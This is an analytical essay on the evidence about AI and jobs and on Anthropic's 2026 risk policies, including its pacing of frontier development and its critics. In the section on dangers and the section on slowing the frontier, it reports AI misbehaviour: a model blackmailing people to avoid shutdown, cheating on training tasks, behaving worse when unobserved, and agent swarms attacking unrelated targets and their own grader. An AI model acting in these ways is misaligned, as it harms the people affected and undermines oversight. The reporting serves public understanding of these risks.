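The best-known evidence of harm is a Stanford paper, *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (2025). Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen used records from ADP, which runs the payroll for millions of American workers, to track employment by age and occupation before and after the release of ChatGPT in late 2022. In the first version of the paper, employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed ones, after allowing for shocks that hit whole companies. Older workers in the same occupations did not see a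 similar decline.

Interest rates rose and the technology boom ended at about the same time, so the timing of the job losses is weak evidence that AI caused them. The losses were concentrated in occupations where the Economic Index showed mostly automation, which is stronger evidence.

*Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025) found that chatbots had, on average, almost no effect on pay or hours in Denmark. The study linked a survey of 25,000 workers in 11 occupations exposed to AI, at 7,000 workplaces, to official records, and it ruled out average effects larger than 1%. Users reported saving about 3% of their working time. This is strong evidence about chatbots up to 2024, but it predates the widespread use of AI agents. Average pay and hours in an occupation can also stay flat while employers hire fewer beginners.

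In *Labor market impacts of AI*, Massenkoff and McCrory (2026) measured workers' exposure to AI by combining what language models could do in theory with what people use Claude for, giving more weight to automated use. They compared the most exposed quarter of American workers with those who had no exposure and found no systematic rise in unemployment since ChatGPT's release. The rate at which people aged 22 to 25 started jobs in exposed occupations was about 14% lower than in 2022, though the difference was barely statistically significant. According to TechInformed, Anthropic corrected the job-start chart three days after publication because its labels for the two groups were reversed.

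In his July 2026 essay, McCrory pointed to June's 4.2% unemployment rate and to about as many job openings as unemployed people, Lichtenberg reports. Newer government data still showed no relative rise in unemployment among the workers most exposed to AI. McCrory attributes this to AI's uneven abilities. Every occupation in O*NET includes tasks that Claude doesn't handle, and complex work still needs people to direct Claude and catch its mistakes. But he also noted weaker hiring of young workers in exposed jobs.

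Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), published in November, suggests how AI can reduce hiring without layoffs. It is based on 66 interviews that Wilmers, Massenkoff and McCrory conducted at 58 companies that use Claude. Neely (2026) reports in *AI's job impact is showing up in the hiring plan* that two thirds of the companies were hiring less because of AI, while only two described someone losing a job because the position was eliminated. Most of the reductions came from companies growing without adding the staff they would otherwise have needed, and about a third came from not replacing people who resigned. One company cut the number of document reviewers it planned to hire by more than 90%. The companies are Anthropic's customers, so they probably use AI more than most firms, and we can't infer from the interviews how common this is across the economy.

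Anthropic is an even more extreme case. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) found in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that by August, AI agents directed by employees worked six hours for every hour an employee worked. Junior positions fell from 27% of technical hires in early 2025 to 9% in 2026, according to the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻's *Anthropic发布内部就业报告* (2026). The junior share of technical staff fell from 21% to 14%, but the company tripled in size within a year. If technical staff grew at the same rate, Anthropic now employs about twice as many junior technical workers as before. A company that isn't growing would have to employ fewer junior workers to reduce their share by the same amount.

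Some evidence points in the other direction. Windfall Trust's *Brief #14* describes a study by Ramp and the workforce data firm Revelio Labs, in which heavy users of AI increased their headcount by 10 to 12% compared with similar firms that adopted it more slowly. Early-career headcount grew too. But the heavy users may have taken business from competitors, so total employment may not have risen. Lichtinger and Hosseini, of Harvard, also point out that firms may start spending on AI because they are growing.

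### How far this conflicts with Amodei's warnings

Lichtenberg sees a sharp tension between McCrory's essay and Amodei's warnings. He argues that if AI were already replacing junior lawyers and analysts on a large scale, the unemployment rate in those occupations should have started to diverge from the rate in others. This is a fair objection to the short end of Amodei's one-to-five-year forecast, since the first year passed without any sign of mass unemployment.

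However, the forecast runs until May 2030, while McCrory's goes only to July 2027. McCrory also accepts that much more disruptive outcomes are possible if AI begins to automate innovation. The two men mainly disagree about how soon the disruption will come and how large it will be. The hiring slowdown that Axios expected first is close to what the 58 companies reported.

Korinek and colleagues consider the muted job data compatible with AI's effect staying small, but also with the economy being at the very beginning of a much larger change. Their scenarios hardly differ before the end of 2027, so job data from 2026 provide little evidence about which one will happen.

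A rough calculation shows why. If about half of the 1.4% of work that people did with AI in mid-2026 was automation, as on Claude.ai, AI had taken over about 0.7% of the country's work. More than 3% of American employees leave or lose their jobs in a typical month, so employers could adjust by leaving a small fraction of those jobs unfilled. People looking for a first job would be the most likely to notice.

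Even a larger effect might take time to show up in the unemployment rate, which also doesn't count young people who never enter the workforce. Windfall Trust therefore suggests tracking hiring as an early warning sign.

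## How Anthropic weighs growth against catastrophic risk

Amodei expects many of AI's benefits to arrive without much help from him, so he spends more of his effort on the risks. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, he wrote that market forces drive AI development and that many of its benefits seem inevitable unless the risks derail everything. He added that the risks aren't predetermined and that people's actions can greatly change their likelihood. An extra hour of work on safety should therefore matter more than an extra hour promoting medicines that companies already want to sell.

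This explains where effort matters most but doesn't settle how much growth would be worth giving up for safety. Amodei had to face that question in 2026, when he decided AI was advancing too fast.

### The dangers besides job loss

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei imagines 50 million people, all far more capable than any Nobel Prize winner, appearing somewhere in the world in about 2027. He then describes what a national security adviser should fear from them.

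Powerful AI models might have goals of their own. Amodei worries that training is unpredictable and gives models strange habits nobody intended, but he rejects the theory that powerful AI will inevitably seek power, which he thinks mistakes a vague argument for proof. In one experiment, Claude cheated on training tasks after researchers told it not to, concluded that it must be a bad person and became destructive in other ways. In another, it blackmailed fictional employees who could shut it down. Testing may miss such problems. One model behaved worse when researchers altered its internal state so that it believed nobody was evaluating it.

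Obedient AI could also help someone commit mass murder. At present, few people who are able to make a biological weapon want to, because a trained virologist usually has a career and a lot to lose. Amodei fears that AI will give the same ability to a "disturbed loner". By mid-2025, Anthropic's measurements suggested that AI might be doubling or tripling the likelihood of success in several relevant areas. The company added filters that block dangerous answers. In some models, these filters account for close to 5% of running costs.

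A government could use AI to seize power or keep it forever, with drone armies, total surveillance and personalized propaganda. Dictators have always needed people to carry out their orders, and people sometimes refuse. Amodei worries most about the Chinese Communist Party, followed by democracies with advanced AI, other undemocratic countries with large data centers, and then AI companies. He also fears that a few people could become rich enough to control government policy, and that very fast progress could have harmful effects that nobody foresees.

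Measures against one danger can make another worse. Building AI carefully takes time, which authoritarian countries could use to catch up, and an overreaction to AI-assisted terrorism could create a surveillance state. Amodei still thinks the odds are good if people act decisively and carefully.

### Why Anthropic builds AI anyway

Amodei argues that refusing to build AI because of these risks would either deprive people of its benefits or leave the technology to authoritarian powers. In January he wrote that if one company doesn't build powerful AI, others will do so nearly as fast. On this view, Anthropic can't do much about whether powerful AI arrives, but it can influence how companies build it.

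Amodei calls his method a "race to the top". *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) explains how it works in recruitment. When people join Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. After a few such messages, he says, other companies become much more interested in the practice. This works better if Anthropic is the leading company, but he admits that being ahead also speeds up the whole field.

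The evidence for this is mostly Amodei's own account. The pressure probably works best for practices that cost little. Some competitors adopted filters against biological weapons, but Amodei worried in January that companies could drop the filters to save money, and he wrote that no single company could solve this problem voluntarily. His strategy therefore needs laws as well as companies that set a good example.

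### Strict rules for AI, faster approval for its inventions

Until 2026 Anthropic mainly supported transparency laws, such as California's SB 53, which require large developers to disclose their safety procedures and report serious incidents. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei argues that such laws are no longer enough. He wants the government to regulate frontier models, the most capable at a given time, somewhat like airplanes. Independent testers would examine every model above a threshold of computing power for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could accelerate the other three. The government could block or reverse a release, but only because of these dangers and with protections against political favoritism.

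Amodei is more worried about regulators slowing progress on the things AI helps invent. A new drug typically spends seven to eight years in the regulatory process, partly because regulators assume many candidates won't work or won't be safe. He expects AI to produce more and better candidates, which would overload the system. He wants agencies to decide now what evidence would convince them to accept AI predictions of toxicity in place of some animal tests, so they can switch quickly once the methods work.

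The two halves fit together fairly well. Regulators have long experience with drugs and little with frontier AI, and a bad drug mostly harms the people who take it, while a pandemic spreads to everyone. The split would also protect much of the growth Amodei hopes for, because he expects it to come from science and medicine. But some inventions are themselves dangerous. Amodei warns about "mirror life", organisms built from mirror-image molecules that existing organisms might be unable to digest. A powerful enough AI might discover how to make them, so faster approval can't apply to everything AI invents.

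### Slowing the frontier

On September 12, 2026, Amodei went further and called for slower progress in AI itself. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) says he changed his mind partly because AI had been advancing drastically faster since about that summer. He attributes this mainly to AI helping to build the next generation of AI, which researchers call recursive self-improvement. He fears that, if unchecked, it could outrun people's ability to understand and control the results.

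The other was an incident in July, when a swarm of OpenAI agents that were supposed to be taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. They attacked targets unrelated to their task, sacrificed themselves for the group and tried to hack the system that graded them. The damage was small, but Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Anthropic had seen milder incidents with its own models, and he thinks every frontier company should act as if the July incident had happened to it.

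He proposes three steps, which companies and governments don't have to take strictly in order:

1. **Embedded evaluators.** Each frontier company gives outsiders, such as the nonprofit METR, the kind of access its employees have. They check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and examine how it trains its models. Anthropic committed to this step alone.
2. **Democratic coordination.** Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress. Some of these agreements would be legally difficult without government support.
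3. **Global coordination.** Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously how hard it is to verify compliance.

Amodei wants companies to keep training models but take enough time to make them safe. He believes an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong, if researchers spent it on alignment, which means making models reliably act as people intend. He thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because models were too weak to show the problems that matter. He compares studying alignment on those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models can deceive and cheat, so researchers can learn from them directly.

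The extra time could also delay cures. Amodei's father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. If AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years, as Amodei believes, delaying it by a year could mean another year of deaths from them.

Amodei's plan also seems to conflict with his earlier writing. In 2024 he wrote that the basic development of AI seemed inevitable, and in January 2026 he wrote that even substantially slowing it was "fundamentally untenable", because authoritarian countries would keep developing it.

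Part of the conflict is only apparent, because something inevitable can still be delayed. In January, Amodei already thought a slight slowdown was possible if the United States and its allies denied China advanced chips, because they would gain a lead and could use some of it for safety. The September plan relies on the same idea, but the lead may be too small. According to *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’* (Parekh, 2026), Amodei says American labs are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of China. That isn't enough for a delay of one to two years unless export controls widen the gap or China slows down too, and in January he saw no way to convince authoritarian governments to stop.

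### From a promise to pause to a 14-day wait

Anthropic once made a firmer promise in its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules tying safeguards to dangerous capabilities. The first version, published in September 2023, committed Anthropic to pause developing more powerful models, or delay their release, whenever it couldn't meet the safety requirements for them.

In February 2026, Anthropic replaced this with a much weaker condition. *Time* magazine reported that the company would now delay development if it both considered itself the leader in the AI race and judged the risk of catastrophe to be significant. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told the magazine that it wouldn't help anyone for the company to stop while competitors carried on.

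The new policy relies more on published goals and risk reports. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) say the company met one goal in October, almost three months early, by building an automated system that finds ways around its chemical and biological weapon filters at least as well as the hundreds of people in its bug bounty program. Anthropic can revise such goals, and missing one doesn't oblige it to stop training. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) describes another goal, a policy framework on the speed of AI development.

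Amodei defends flexibility by arguing that rules written in advance often target the wrong things. In a June footnote, he says requirements that matter very little could take up 95% of a company's compliance work while some of the biggest risks aren't covered. This is a good reason to revise the tests that trigger a pause, but a weaker reason to give up the promise to pause.

On November 10, in an amended filing for its stock market listing, Anthropic said it had met its policy's threshold for AI-accelerated research. The threshold is met if the company observes or expects a large enough speed-up, and Anthropic based its statement on what it expected. Five days earlier, METR had estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025.

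Anthropic kept developing AI, but on November 30 Amodei announced that it had delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. It had also paused general releases of new frontier models until its misuse filters improved, and was moving more than 100 additional employees to safety and security. Whenever Anthropic finishes training a model that outperforms all earlier ones, it will now wait 14 days before using that model to make later ones more capable, though safety researchers can use it immediately. Amodei calls these steps experiments, according to Parekh.

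Amodei wants the law to require a waiting period of 60 to 90 days, but the wait in Anthropic's own experiment is 14 days. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) attributes the gap to the pressure on AI labs to balance safety against investors' demands for new models. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) finds 14 days so inadequate that he is almost speechless. He assumes, optimistically in his view, that six more generations of Claude will follow once self-improvement takes off. The 14-day waits would then add up to 84 days, far short of the extra time Amodei asked for in September. The waits under his proposed law would add up to about 12 to 18 months, which is roughly what he asked for.

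Amodei still calls stopping or pausing AI development "infeasible and undesirable", though he adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe nobody could build AI safely. He is more willing to accept a halt that binds everyone. His proposed law would block the training or release of models whose safety and security hadn't kept up with their capabilities.

### How much risk would faster growth justify?

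Charles Jones, the Stanford economist who wrote the weak-links paper with Tonetti, modeled this tradeoff in *The A.I. Dilemma: Growth versus Existential Risk* (2023). His model is not Anthropic's policy, but it shows what anyone setting such a policy has to weigh.

Suppose AI makes consumption grow at a rate g, and each year of using it carries a probability δ of human extinction. Society chooses the number of years T before it stops. Expected well-being is the chance of surviving multiplied by the well-being of the survivors:

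e^(−δT) × u(c₀e^(gT))

Here c₀ is consumption today and u is the well-being people get from consumption. In Jones's example, g is 10% and δ is 1%. He assumes that a year of life is currently worth about six times what a person consumes in a year. A 1% risk of extinction is then as bad as losing 6% of consumption, and people gain 10%, so they should go ahead. As they get richer, they have more to lose, and extra consumption adds less to their well-being. They should stop when a year of life is worth g/δ = 10 times a year's consumption.

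How soon that happens depends on how quickly the benefit of extra income shrinks as people get richer. Economists measure this with a number called γ, which also describes aversion to risk. With log utility (γ = 1), every doubling of income adds the same amount of well-being. At γ = 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before.

| γ | Years of using AI | Final consumption compared with today | Total risk of extinction |
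| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 (log utility) | 40 | 55 times | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.6 times | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.3 times | 2% |

With log utility, people would accept a one-in-three chance of extinction to become 55 times as rich, but with slightly stronger risk aversion they would accept very little risk. If the yearly risk were 2% instead of 1%, they shouldn't start at all, for any γ in the table.

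Jones found that longer lives change this result, because extra years don't lose value the way extra money does. Suppose, as a rough example, that people have a 1% chance of dying each year and value each future year 1% less than the one before. If AI halved their death rate, their remaining life would be worth a third more to them, and they would accept a one-time extinction risk of up to 25% even if they got no richer. This helps Amodei's case for building AI, since he expects AI to do so much for medicine. But this calculation counts only people alive today, and anyone who also cares about future generations should accept much less risk.

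Amodei would object that Jones treats the risk as fixed. In the November essay he rejects the comparison of building AI to rolling dice, because careful developers can reduce the risk. Jones's model can account for this, since its result depends only on the ratio of δ to g. Slowing down is worthwhile if it reduces the yearly risk by a larger proportion than it reduces growth. For example, halving growth would be worthwhile if it cut the risk by three quarters. However, the model doesn't count people who die while waiting for cures, and nobody knows how much a slower pace would reduce the risk.

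### Critics of Anthropic's motives and conduct

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) thinks Amodei is sincere but puts his commercial ambitions first. In September Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public and talking of a $30 trillion market, and Amodei wasn't worried enough to delay the sale. Karpf also says that all of Amodei's proposals benefit Anthropic. He expects evaluators embedded at Anthropic to fail without government enforcement, because they will sit beside much better-paid employees and apply for jobs there.

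Amodei replies that Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue or part of its lead for safety, and he wants the law to require embedded evaluators everywhere. The early evidence on METR's independence is mixed. METR publicly criticized Anthropic's August risk report for understating how much AI was speeding up research, which a captured evaluator would probably not have done. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying the evidence could help other developers move faster. The training delay doesn't settle the question of motives either. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's shares rose about 7% after the announcement.

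Many people who share Amodei's fears think Anthropic makes the danger worse. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, says the company races toward superintelligence to race to the top, and gets others to do both. He thinks this is a bad deal because he considers Anthropic's own safety standards woefully inadequate. On the day of Anthropic's market debut, Jacob Coxon, who resigned from the company in September over the risk of extinction, spoke to more than 100 protesters who wanted a ban on recursive self-improvement. In October the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio urged employees who prioritize safety to leave the frontier companies.

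Amodei answers that competitors would build powerful AI without Anthropic, and with less pressure to be careful. This supports having a safety-minded company near the frontier, but not necessarily in the lead. He concedes in a footnote that the race to the top still works, though less powerfully, for a company that isn't leading. Mowshowitz cites this concession against him, and I think most readers would agree that Amodei hasn't shown that the extra influence of leading is worth the extra acceleration.

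Other critics accuse Amodei of exaggerating the danger, or of seeking rules that would keep competitors out. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, opposed the September plan, and Parekh writes that Washington called it a hoax. Amodei replies that people worry about AI because the risks are real, and that better marketing wouldn't help. He points out that SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act exempt companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue. That is a good answer to the charge that Anthropic wants to crush start-ups, but it doesn't address Karpf's complaint that the rules would require large competitors to do what Anthropic already does.

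The most concrete criticism concerns a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress and that Politico published on October 16. *The Next Web* reported that safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Anthropic's bill wouldn't require evaluators to have a license, would let the government block a model only by showing a court that a catastrophe was imminent, and would override some state laws. Anthropic said its wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

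The draft was also weaker than Amodei's June essay, in which he said the government should authorize and inspect any private testers. In November he asked for testing by the government or licensed organizations, and wrote that states should be free to go further than federal law in most areas. The next text Anthropic takes to Congress will be better evidence of what it wants than either essay.
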